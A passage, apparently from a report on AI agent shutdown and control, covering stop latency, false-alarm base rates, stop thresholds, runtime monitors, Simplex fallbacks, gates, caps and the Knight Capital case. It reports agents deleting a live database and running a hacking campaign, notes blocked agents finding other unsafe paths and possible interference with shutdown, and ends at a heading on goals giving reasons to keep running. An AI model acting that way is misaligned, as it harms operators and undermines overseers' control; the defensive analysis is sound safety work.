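The chess argument suggests that a safety team should not rely on predicting a very capable agent's exact next move. Predicting that the agent will succeed is not enough, because it could succeed in a harmful way. Statistical forecasts are still possible and can justify stopping a whole class of runs, such as any job on a nearly full disk.

The computational argument means that a checker which must handle any program and never give a wrong answer will sometimes give no answer. The safety team then has to decide what to do with the undecided cases. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 runs, of which 20 would delete records without permission. A checker correctly clears 9,500 runs, correctly flags 12 as harmful and cannot decide about the other 488. If the team stops only the 12, eight harmful runs go ahead. If it also stops the 488 undecided runs, it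 prevents every unauthorized deletion but loses 480 harmless runs. A team that accepts this loss can stop every harmful run without solving the halting problem, as long as the checker's definition of harm is right.

The forecast must also be ready before the harmful action. Pérez-Acle's result implies that a checker that is always right takes, in the worst case, about as long as the program it checks. The team could pause the agent until the checker finishes, but this could double the length of a run. If the agent keeps working, the records may be gone before the checker finishes.

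Neither argument prevents a stop that needs no forecast, such as a limit of 200 tool calls or a gate on deletion commands.

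## How long a stop takes, and why alarms are hard to act on

A stop that needs no forecast still takes time, and the agent keeps working until the stop takes effect.

### The four parts of a stop

Suppose the coding agent starts deleting sales records in batches at 2:00 pm. After 40 seconds, a monitor detects that the table is shrinking and pages an engineer. The engineer opens the log, works out that nobody asked for the deletions, and six minutes later clicks the button that ends the run. The command takes a second to reach the server, and the database takes another nine seconds to cancel the current batch.

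The stop latency is the sum of these four parts, and it has to satisfy

detection + decision + transmission + halting < time to harm.

Here the total is 40 + 360 + 1 + 9 = 410 seconds, and the engineer's decision takes 360 of those seconds, or 88%. The times on both sides of the inequality are measured from the first detectable sign of trouble.

Whether 410 seconds is fast enough depends on the database. If it keeps deleted rows recoverable for an hour, the retailer loses nothing. If deletion is immediately permanent, the first batch is gone within seconds, before any engineer could save it, and the stop protects only the batches the agent hasn't reached. The retailer can therefore limit its losses by keeping deleted rows for longer, even if the stop gets no faster.

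### Chemical plants and cars

Safety engineers have worked with the same condition for decades. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* gives the definition from IEC 61508-2, an international standard. Process safety time is the period between a failure in an industrial process, or in its control system, and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. If a reactor's cooling pump fails and the vessel would burst ten minutes later, the process safety time is ten minutes.

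*Configuring the safety program*, part of a manual for industrial controllers, requires the maximum response time of a safety function to be shorter than the process safety time. A system that usually responds in two minutes but sometimes takes twelve would therefore not meet this requirement for this reactor.

The safety system may not have the full ten minutes, because it cannot respond to a failure that its instruments have not yet detected. The reading that sets off the system is called the trip point. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) separates the time a process takes to reach the trip point from the time left after that. If the reactor's pressure takes four minutes to reach the trip point, the system has six minutes to act. The time to harm for an AI model corresponds to those six minutes.

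Engineers also leave a margin. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* warns that equipment responds more slowly as it ages and advises designing for its response time at the end of its service life. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time* recommends completing the response within half the process safety time, because estimates of that time are uncertain.

Carmakers use a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval. The standard ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from a fault in a car's electronics to a possible hazardous event. *FTTI* (2024), a short tutorial, gives the example of a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, with an interval of 500 milliseconds. Few drivers could notice the fault and brake in half a second, so the car has to handle it automatically. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* notes that ISO 26262 has separate names for the time to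 detect a fault and the time to handle it.

Dividing up the interval is hard even for cars. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 calls for this division but gives very little guidance on how to do it. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) adds that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

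The problem is worse for an AI agent. Chemists can calculate how fast the pressure in a reactor will rise, but the time an agent takes to do permanent damage depends on its next few actions, which its developers can't reliably predict. The cautious approach would be to use the minimum time, as the carmakers do. For an agent with permission to delete the sales table, that is however long one delete command takes.

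### How fast agents act

A single AI agent acts much more slowly than people often imagine, although a large enough system can generate on the order of thousands of tokens before a person can blink.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 357,161 steps from the everyday work of 43 developers with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A step is one call to the model plus any tool calls that result. The median speed was 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex, or about 21 and 29 milliseconds per token. Newer models can be faster. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a speed of 103 tokens a second, or about 10 milliseconds per token. Mercury 2, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, produces 939 tokens a second, or about one per millisecond.

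Whole actions take much longer. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the model took a median of 4.9 seconds per step and the tools 0.1 seconds. A few very long steps raised the averages to 11.5 and 16.8 seconds. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) measured customer-service agents that gave shorter replies. These agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for the model at each step, and 90% of the waits were between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Each extra output token added about 19 milliseconds, but a longer conversation made no measurable difference. Web agents seem to be about as slow, since one in *MyAG* (2026) took an average of 3.66 seconds to click on something.

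Models that reason for a long time before answering are even slower. At its maximum effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 takes 232 seconds to produce the first token of its answer. A monitor that could read the reasoning as the model wrote it might get almost four minutes' warning of an action.

Developers should not count on agents staying this slow. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' data had 214 tokens of output, which Mercury 2 could write in under a quarter of a second. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode up to 2.5 times as fast as the normal mode. A stop that was quick enough for last year's model may be too slow for its replacement.

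Many agents working at once can also act quickly as a group. If a company runs 50 agents and each acts every two seconds, together they take 25 actions a second. A stop that takes one second lets 25 more actions through, and one that takes 30 minutes lets through 45,000. Two seconds per action is fast for today's coding agents. Zhu and colleagues found an average of about 28 seconds per step. At that rate, the same 50 agents would complete about 3,200 steps in half an hour, still far more than anyone could read in that time.

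### One action or thousands

Most of those 45,000 actions would probably be harmless. The damage a slow stop allows depends on how many actions the harm requires, and two incidents from 2026 are near opposite ends of that range.

In April, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder said that a single request to the company's cloud provider had removed the database and the backups stored with it. PC Gamer reports that the provider helped resolve the problem, so the deletion was apparently reversible, but it still caused a 30-hour outage.

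An engineer who received an alarm at the start of those nine seconds would barely have had time to read it. The agent had run into a problem with its credentials while doing a routine task in a test environment, and that may have been an earlier sign. But agents often run into such problems and rarely delete a database afterward.

The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July took much longer. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* gives Hugging Face's count of more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. If the agents had spread these evenly, they would have taken one about every 25 seconds, and a stop 30 minutes after the first would have let through about 70, or 0.4%. Some of those 70 might have done damage, but a stop that early would have prevented nearly all of the attack if somebody had noticed it starting.

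### How long monitors and people take

The speed of an automated monitor depends largely on when it reads the agent's work. In March 2026 an OpenAI researcher wrote in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that a model was checking 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and that more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. If an agent did something harmful early in a two-hour session, the review could come more than two hours later. Such a monitor helps show how agents misbehave, but it would not have helped PocketOS.

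A careful review can take longer than the work itself. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), agents spent 25 to 41 seconds on a trivial programming task, and three AI judges then spent 128 to 178 seconds evaluating the result. The judges were grading quality, and a safety monitor that looks for a few specific dangers could be much faster. But a monitor that must judge whether an unusual command makes sense in context needs more time.

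People's response times vary even more. Someone waiting for a light can press a button in about a quarter of a second, but someone who has to read a log first needs minutes. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message to an agent, and a tenth of their replies took more than 20.6 minutes. They were doing ordinary work, so staff on call would presumably respond faster. Still, if a safety team follows the rule from chemical plants and plans for the maximum, the slowest tenth of replies matters more than the median.

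Somebody has to answer several questions between responding to an alarm and ordering a shutdown. Those listed in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) include where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them. A company can answer some of these in advance, but not whether a particular alarm is real. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

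Transmission is usually quick by comparison. For some of Sreenivasa's test calls, the network round trip to the server took about 200 milliseconds. Halting can take longer, because a command that is already running may continue after the agent's run ends. About 4% of the tool calls in Zhu and colleagues' data lasted more than a minute.

### Ten true alarms in a thousand

The decision takes so long mainly because most alarms are false, even if the monitor is very good.

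Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and ten of these are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms, and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

The chance that an alarm is true is therefore 9.9 / 1,009.9, or just under 1%. The monitor misjudges only a small share of actions, but harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that false alarms far outnumber true ones. Statisticians call the share of harmful actions the base rate, and people who hear that a monitor is "99% accurate" often forget to account for it.

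If an engineer needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the company needs about 168 hours of work a day to check them all, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. With only three people on duty, it can check 18 alarms an hour while about 42 arrive. After eight hours, more than 190 alarms are in the queue, and a new one waits nearly 11 hours. Engineers can shorten the wait for the most alarming cases by checking them first, but then they depend on the monitor to rank them correctly.

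The work is also discouraging. An engineer who checks 48 alarms in a shift has about a 62% chance of finding no true ones. After a few weeks of this, it would be natural to start closing alarms without much thought.

Catching all ten harmful actions would add only one true alarm every ten days. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms a day, and 9% of alarms would be true. For half of alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 100,000.

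The company could instead have a second monitor check everything the first one flags. If the second had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only one false alarm a day would remain, and about 91% of the remaining alarms would be true. In practice, both monitors would probably wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate commands. If the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the share of true alarms would rise only to about 2%.

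### When an alarm justifies a stop

An alarm that is 99% likely to be false may still be a good reason to stop an agent, if ignoring a real alarm would do far more harm than stopping the agent needlessly.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent will do harm if it continues, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *M* the cost of missing a stop that was needed. If the team stops the agent, it has made a mistake only if the agent was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the team lets the agent continue, the expected cost is *pM*. Stopping is cheaper when

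*pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a missed stop is ten times as bad as a needless one, the team should stop the agent only when the chance that the alarm is true is above 1/11, or about 9%. If that chance is 1%, the team should let the agent continue unless further evidence makes the alarm more likely to be true. If a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the team should stop the agent on the same alarm.

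The daily totals give the same result. Stopping on every alarm means 1,000 needless stops, which cost 1,000*C*, and 9.9 useful ones. When *M* is 10*C*, the useful stops save 99*C*, so the policy costs far more than it saves. When *M* is 1,000*C*, they save 9,900*C*, so the policy is well worth its cost even though nearly all of the stops are needless.

The cost *C* depends on how much the team shuts down. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a broader intervention may cause more collateral damage. Suppose the harm would cost $50,000:

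| What the team stops | Cost of a needless stop | Stop if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One run | $50 | 0.1% |
| All of the retailer's agents | $5,000 | 9% |
| The model, for every customer | $5,000,000 | 99% |

A 1% alarm justifies ending one run but not shutting down all of the retailer's agents. A broader stop could be justified if the possible harm were much larger or if the team couldn't tell which run was responsible.

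The rule assumes the stop arrives in time. If it prevents the harm only a fraction *q* of the time, the threshold becomes roughly *C* / (*C* + *qM*). With *M* at 1,000*C* and a stop that works one time in 20, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 2%, and the 1% alarm no longer justifies stopping. So a slow stop prevents less harm, and the team has less reason to use it.

Nobody will know *p*, *C* and *M* exactly. In particular, a company that has seen only a handful of harmful actions can't be very confident about what share of its alarms are true. But rough estimates are often good enough. If the threshold is 0.1%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 1% or 3%.

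A harder problem is that the person deciding may not bear all of the losses from a missed stop. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who says that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, because shutting down a system has competitive and operational costs. Suppose a missed stop would cost 1,000*C* in total, but 99% of that would fall on other people. The company would lose only 10*C*, so its threshold for stopping would be a 9% probability of harm when 0.1% should be enough, and it would ignore the 1% alarm.

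Records of past incidents are consistent with some reluctance to stop AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) found that somebody had stopped the system in 31.7% of 120 incidents with autonomous agents, compared with 17.6% of 883 incidents with AI systems that were not agents. Many of the incidents without agents involved deepfakes, defamation and similar harms, which are often complete by the time anyone hears of them. About two thirds of the incidents with agents also ended without a stop, which is harder to explain, but some may have been over too quickly for anyone to stop the system.

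### Automatic stops and human decisions

A company could have software stop an agent as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, without waiting for a person to decide. This would cut the decision from minutes to milliseconds. For harms that take a few seconds, like the one at PocketOS, a stop that waits for a person would almost certainly be too slow.

But the software would also act on every false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, a harmless run of 200 actions has an 18% chance of being stopped. Some of those runs would end halfway through a change to the database. An engineer might have known that the suspicious deletion was part of a scheduled clean-up and let it finish. If needless stops become a daily nuisance, employees will look for ways to switch the monitor off.

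Chemical plants can combine the two approaches by setting an alarm at one level and an automatic trip at a more extreme one, as PTQ shows. The operators may be able to correct the problem after the alarm, but if the reading keeps climbing to the second level, the trip activates without their input. The retailer could similarly page an engineer when the monitor finds a command suspicious, and automatically cut off the agent's database access if the sales table loses more than 1% of its rows in a minute.

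A rule about row counts would cause few false stops, because it relies on a measurement rather than a judgement about what the agent is trying to do. However, it covers only the harm its author thought of, so an agent that overwrote every price with zero would not set it off. Plant engineers have fewer failures to anticipate, because a reactor can go wrong in fewer ways than an agent with access to a company's computers.

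Another compromise is to pause the agent automatically and let a person decide whether to resume it. The agent takes no new actions while paused, so the ten minutes an engineer spends on the log no longer count towards the stop latency. A needless pause also does less harm than a needless stop, so the threshold for pausing can be lower. The company would still need enough engineers to check 1,000 alarms a day, or its agents would spend most of their time waiting.

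The software needs a default for when nobody answers. OpenAI is working on a system to end evaluations when paged staff do not respond within a short time. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a message every minute and stop working if it did not arrive. Either design limits how long the decision can take, which an engineer must know to check the latency condition for the worst case. With Nitzberg's design, however, a two-minute network failure would shut down every healthy system that depended on the message.

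Companies can also make needless stops cheaper. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. If the retailer's staff can do the agents' work by hand for a day, a needless stop of all its agents might cost $250 instead of $5,000. With $50,000 at stake, the threshold then falls from 9% to 0.5%, low enough for the retailer to act on the 1% alarm.

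## What a stop can guarantee when the next action is unknown

To weigh a needless stop against a missed one, the retailer has to estimate how likely the agent is to do harm. Some safeguards work without that estimate. If the database rejects every deletion command, the agent cannot use one to delete sales records, whatever it does next. Computer scientists worked out what such safeguards can and cannot guarantee long before language models were connected to databases.

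### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has information about the steps so far and the step the program is about to take, but not about later ones. Firewalls work this way, and so does a gate that can only end an agent's run.

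Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where any violation shows up in a finite record and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule *P*, there is some step *i* for which

σ[..*i*]τ breaks *P* for every continuation τ,

where σ[..*i*] means the first *i* steps of σ. "The agent never deletes a sales record" is a safety property, because the steps up to the first deletion are enough to prove the violation. A monitor can halt the agent just before that step, and nobody has to foresee it.

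A stop cannot enforce a rule such as "The agent eventually tells the employee that the disk is full." However long the agent has gone without mentioning the disk, it could still do so at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the agent would only ensure that the message never arrives. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except serve that customer, but it cannot make the seller act. Similarly, a stop can guarantee that the retailer's agent never issues a refund above $500, but not that customers receive the refunds they are owed.

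Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by halting the agent. The retailer might want a rule that the agent never locks the sales table for more than five minutes. A finite record would show any violation, but the table may stay locked past the limit even after the agent is halted. Schneider notes that a limit in steps would be enforceable where a limit in seconds is not, since a halted program takes no more steps. Even with a step limit, though, the table could stay locked and customers could be unable to place orders.

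The guarantee also depends on the monitor covering every route to the forbidden action. An agent might delete records with a database command, through a script, or by removing the file that holds the table, and a gate that checks only database commands would miss the other two. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor, so the retailer should keep the gate's rules somewhere the agent has no permission to write.

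### Blocking or altering single actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can drop or insert an action as well as end the whole run. The retailer's monitor could drop a deletion and return an error to the agent, or insert a backup before letting the deletion through. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker wanted monitors to be sound, so that everything they let through obeys the rule, and transparent, so that they do not change the effect of runs that already obeyed it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks everything never lets a violation through.

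Being able to drop and insert actions helps a monitor enforce rules that a run may break briefly on the way to an acceptable result. When the agent moves old records to the archive, each record should end up in exactly one place, but halfway through a batch some are in both. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either block the first half of the move or risk the second half never happening. If the monitor can hold actions back, it can delay both halves and release them together. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) proved that holding actions back lets a monitor enforce rules of this kind, including any that divide a run into complete transactions.

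The gain is smaller for an agent than for many other programs, because an agent usually waits for the result of one tool call before choosing the next. A monitor that holds an action back must therefore give the agent a realistic result in the meantime. This is possible for a database change made inside a transaction, since the database can work out the result before making the change permanent, but not for an email if the agent's next step depends on the recipient's reply. The 2003 report proves that if a monitor must pass each acceptable action through before considering the next, and the program might take any sequence of actions, then the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can drop and insert actions.

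### Handing control to something simpler

Halting some systems is dangerous, such as the control software of an aircraft in flight. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published the Simplex architecture, a design for such cases that switches to a simpler program instead of halting. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

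*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a design with three parts. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, and a decision module can switch between it and a simpler, verified baseline controller. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The advanced controller stays in charge only while the system is sure to remain in a recoverable state.

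With this design, nobody has to judge whether the advanced controller's commands are good. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), explains that the system rejects any command that might take it outside the safe margin and allows the rest. The Boeing 777, his example, has a sophisticated main controller and a second one that uses control laws from the older 747. Engineers had more than 25 years' experience with those laws, and the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle. Sha applies the same reasoning to patients who press a button for more morphine. A hospital cannot verify how a patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

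In the retailer's case, the baseline controller could be a short script that cancels unfinished commands, releases locks and restores the sales table from a backup. The script would also unlock the table that a simple halt leaves locked. If the script needs 200 GB of free disk space, the agent must lose control while that much is still available. Suppose the agent can fill at most 1 GB a second and the decision module checks every 10 seconds. Free space could fall by 10 GB between checks, so the module should switch to the script once less than 210 GB is free. Mehmood and colleagues calculate their margin this way, from the greatest rate of change and the time between checks. They also require a wider margin before the advanced controller takes over again, so control does not keep switching between the two.

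The simple parts have to keep working when the complex part fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee no longer holds if an operating system crash also stops the baseline controller or the decision module. The retailer should therefore run its restore script on a different machine from the agent.

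A more basic difficulty is that some actions cannot be undone. The script can restore a deleted table, but it cannot retrieve a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. The retailer has to prevent such actions.

### When the stop has to begin

A stop that takes time must begin before the harm reaches the limit. Let *B* be the most harm the retailer will accept, *v* the greatest rate at which harm can grow, and *L* the stop latency, counted from the moment the trigger is reached. If the stop triggers when the harm has reached *T*, then up to *vL* more can accumulate before it takes effect. The total stays within the limit if

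*T* + *vL* ≤ *B*, so the latest safe trigger is *T* = *B* − *vL*.

Suppose the agent pays suppliers, and the retailer wants to keep total spending within $10,000. If the agent can spend at most $50 a second and a stop takes 60 seconds, the trigger must be no higher than 10,000 − 50 × 60 = $7,000. If a stop takes 200 seconds, the trigger must be zero. In the 410 seconds the engineer took to stop the deletions, the agent could spend up to $20,500, so no trigger would be low enough.

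The rate *v* has to be the greatest possible rate, not the usual one. An agent that has spent $2 a second all month might spend far more in the next minute, and its developers cannot reliably predict when this will happen. The retailer therefore needs a bank or payment system that blocks spending above $50 a second. This limit has to apply to all its agents combined, because fifty agents with a separate $50 limit each could spend $2,500 a second and reach $10,000 in four seconds.

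The trigger must also allow for the size of individual payments. If the limit of $50 a second means one payment of up to $500 every 10 seconds, the payment that crosses the trigger could overshoot it by almost $500, and six more could follow during the 60 seconds. The safe trigger is then $6,500.

A gate that every payment must pass needs no such margin. It adds the proposed payment to the total so far and blocks the payment if the sum is above $10,000. Because the payment waits for the check, a slow gate wouldn't increase the loss, although it would delay every supplier's money.

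### Gates and caps

The retailer can list the actions it cannot undo, such as permanent deletions, payments and mass emails, and hold each one until a fixed rule or a person approves it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that each fixed rule adds milliseconds of overhead, which is negligible for an agent that takes several seconds over each step.

*ActGov* (2026) describes a gate that first restricts the agent to the fewest tool permissions its task requires and then checks each action against security rules. A language model labels some details of the action, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed rules then determine whether the action is allowed. The model has fewer chances to make a mistake than if it judged the whole action, but a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision.

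Blocking an action can leave the agent unable to finish its job. To reduce this problem, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan first, checks the plan formally against the rules, and uses it to guide the agent after a block. It completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives and never violated the written rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, reports a benchmark on which blocking forbidden actions was enough to raise task success, because those actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

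A person's approval is a weak safeguard if they approve a hundred requests a day without reading them. An approval can also go out of date before the command runs. An engineer might approve a command at 2:00 that deletes 12 temporary rows. If another program then marks 30,000 live orders as temporary by mistake, the command deletes those too when it runs at 2:10. The gate should count the affected rows again inside a transaction, just before the deletion becomes permanent.

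Capping the rate and size of actions limits the damage from those the gate lets through. If the database allows 10,000 deletions a day, erasing all 40 million rows would take about 11 years, which should be long enough for somebody to notice. The cap must apply to the total number of rows deleted, because an agent limited only to 1,000 rows per command could still erase the table in 40,000 commands. It must also cover all agents together, since 50 agents with 10,000 deletions a day each could erase the table in 80 days.

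A cap is a poor safeguard when the harm does not depend on the number it limits. Losing 10,000 old receipts matters much less than losing 10,000 orders that customers have paid for but not yet received. A limit of one email a day would not protect customers if that email contained all their card details.

### Permissions that expire and actions that people can undo

Most stops require a command to reach the agent or its tools. The retailer could instead give the agent database access that lasts 60 seconds and renew it for as long as the monitor finds nothing wrong. If the monitor crashes or the network fails, the agent loses its access without anyone sending a command.

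The length of the permission acts as a delay, because an agent can keep spending until its permission expires. At $50 a second, it could spend $3,000 in the 60 seconds after the last renewal. With a five-minute permission, it could spend $15,000, which is more than the whole cap. A shorter permission gives better protection, but a brief network fault then interrupts more work.

Expiring permissions are not much use if software renews them automatically regardless of what the agent is doing. They still lapse if the connection is lost, but a harmful agent that stays connected keeps them. Like any other halt, expiry may leave a command running or a job half finished.

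The retailer can also make more actions reversible. The database can mark rows as deleted and keep them for 30 days, and the mail server can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Each delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice a mistake and act. Permanent deletion should still have its own gate, or the agent could permanently delete the rows before the 30 days are over.

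Undoing an action does not undo what other people have done because of it. If the agent marks an unpaid order as paid, the warehouse may ship the goods before anyone corrects the record. A delay is also impractical when the agent or a customer needs an immediate answer.

The retailer can use all of these safeguards together. Schneider showed that several halting monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules at once, so each rule can be simple. However, each added monitor can also cause more needless stops.

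### Harmful sequences and harms no rule describes

An agent can leak a customer's details by reading their file and then emailing a supplier, even though each action is ordinary on its own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker can cause harmful combinations like this by hiding instructions in a message or on a website. It finds that most existing defences check one call or prompt at a time and lack a common way to state rules that cover several steps.

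A monitor can enforce such rules if it keeps a record of earlier steps. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which requires the monitor to record only whether the program has read a file yet. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) offers a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, with terms such as "Before" and "After". The retailer could use it to require a backup before any deletion.

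Simple rules about sequences can stop a lot of legitimate work. A coding agent usually reads a file within its first few steps, so under Schneider's example rule it could send nothing for the rest of the run. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that the generic rules in the formal verification study fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. The verification study replayed recorded runs rather than interrupting live ones, but at that rate, a retailer that halted its agent whenever such a rule fired would lose nearly three in ten harmless runs.

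The retailer would prefer a narrower rule that forbids only messages that reveal what was in the file. Schneider showed that no monitor of the kind he studied can enforce exactly that rule. Suppose the agent reads a confidential stock list and then writes "Go ahead" to a supplier. If it would have written "Wait" had stocks been high, the message reveals that they are low. The monitor cannot establish this because it observes only the actual run, not what the agent would have written after reading a different list. It can enforce a stricter rule that prevents such leaks, but that rule will also block some messages that reveal nothing.

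Blocking one route to a harm may lead the agent to another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models have found other unsafe paths after a monitor blocked the direct one, and that such monitors' guarantees cover only one step or a short series of steps. A rule that limits an effect, such as the number of rows missing from a table, is therefore usually better than a rule that blocks a particular command.

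Other harms get through because nobody thought to write a rule against them. The agent might make the sales report load faster by leaving out refunds, and the managers would then see inflated sales and order too much stock. The gates, caps and expiring permissions described so far would not prevent this, because the agent would delete nothing, spend nothing and email nobody, and it has permission to edit the report. Somebody would have to check the new report against the old one.

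### Knight Capital and the checks before each trade

Stock markets have dealt with machines that act faster than people for much longer than AI developers have. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, noted that computers were sending orders in milliseconds or even microseconds. Some brokers let customers send orders directly to an exchange without any prior checks, a practice known as "naked" access.

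The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Checking the orders one at a time without falling behind would allow at most a millisecond for each, so only software could do it.

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the market. The checks must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer cannot loosen its own limits. The checks do not require predicting what the trading program will do next.

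A missing check in its trading software cost the brokerage firm Knight Capital over $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, which still had an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of its own and made over 4 million trades, for more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes.

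If the loss had grown steadily, it would have been about $170,000 a second, so a firm that wanted to lose no more than $10 million would have had to stop all trading within 59 seconds of the first bad order. At Knight, people were still trying to find the cause. The firm had no procedure for responding and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those servers too.

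An internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The tool they were watching did not display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

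A fixed rule could have prevented most of the loss even if nobody knew about the old program. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it. If customers have ordered 1,000 shares and the system has already bought them, a gate can refuse the next order whatever the reason for it. A gate protects only against faults that occur before an action reaches it, so Knight's existing checks missed this fault, which arose after them in the last system before the market.

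Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight, and the firm had concluded that it complied. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The case is strong evidence that people cannot be the only safeguard at this speed, but weaker evidence about how well automatic checks work at firms that have them, because it does not include the bad orders those checks blocked.

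### Why an agent is harder to bound than a stream of orders

An order to buy shares has only a few fields, including the stock, quantity and price. A broker can multiply the quantity by the price to get the order's value, add that to a running total and compare the total with a limit. All orders reach the market through known connections, so the broker knows where to put a check that can block them.

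A coding agent can write a command of any length, and that command can start another program. The command's effect may depend on files that the gate has not read, and no general procedure can work out the effect of every program in advance. The retailer also has no obvious figure for *v*, since one command might delete one row or 40 million. There is also no single unit for *B*, because lost records, leaked addresses and angry customers can't be added into one total as dollars can.

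*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies the work of Schneider and of Ligatti and colleagues to AI agents, lists four assumptions that may not hold for them. A rule may depend on a fallible judge, an action may be irreversible, an action may carry an unlimited amount of data, and untrusted content may influence what the agent proposes. A rule against emailing personal data depends on a fallible judge, because a person or system has to decide whether each message contains any. If the judge misses 1% of such messages and the agent tries to send 200 in a year, about two will get out. The retailer then has only an estimate of risk, with the same weaknesses as any other failure rate measured in tests.

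The retailer can limit what its agent does without predicting its next action by enforcing rules in the systems the agent acts on. If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete rows, the database will reject the deletion whether the request comes from a command, a script or a program the agent has just written. Keeping the database on a separate machine prevents the agent from deleting the underlying files. The email server, payment system and cloud account each need their own limits, because the agent can reach them without going through the database.

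These restrictions also limit how much the agent can help the employee who wanted a faster report. An agent that can only read tables and build indexes will solve the problem if a missing index is the cause. If the fault is in the report's code, the agent needs permission to change that code, and the database's restrictions will not prevent it from leaving the refunds out of the report.

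## Whether a model can be relied on to accept being stopped

If the retailer cancels the coding agent's database password, the agent loses its access whatever it does next. A message telling the agent to stop is less certain to work, because the model may respond by ending the run or by requesting another tool call. Developers can't predict that response any better than they can predict the model's other actions. An agent with broad permissions on its own machine might also interfere with a shutdown method that doesn't depend on its reply.

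### Why most goals give a reason to keep running

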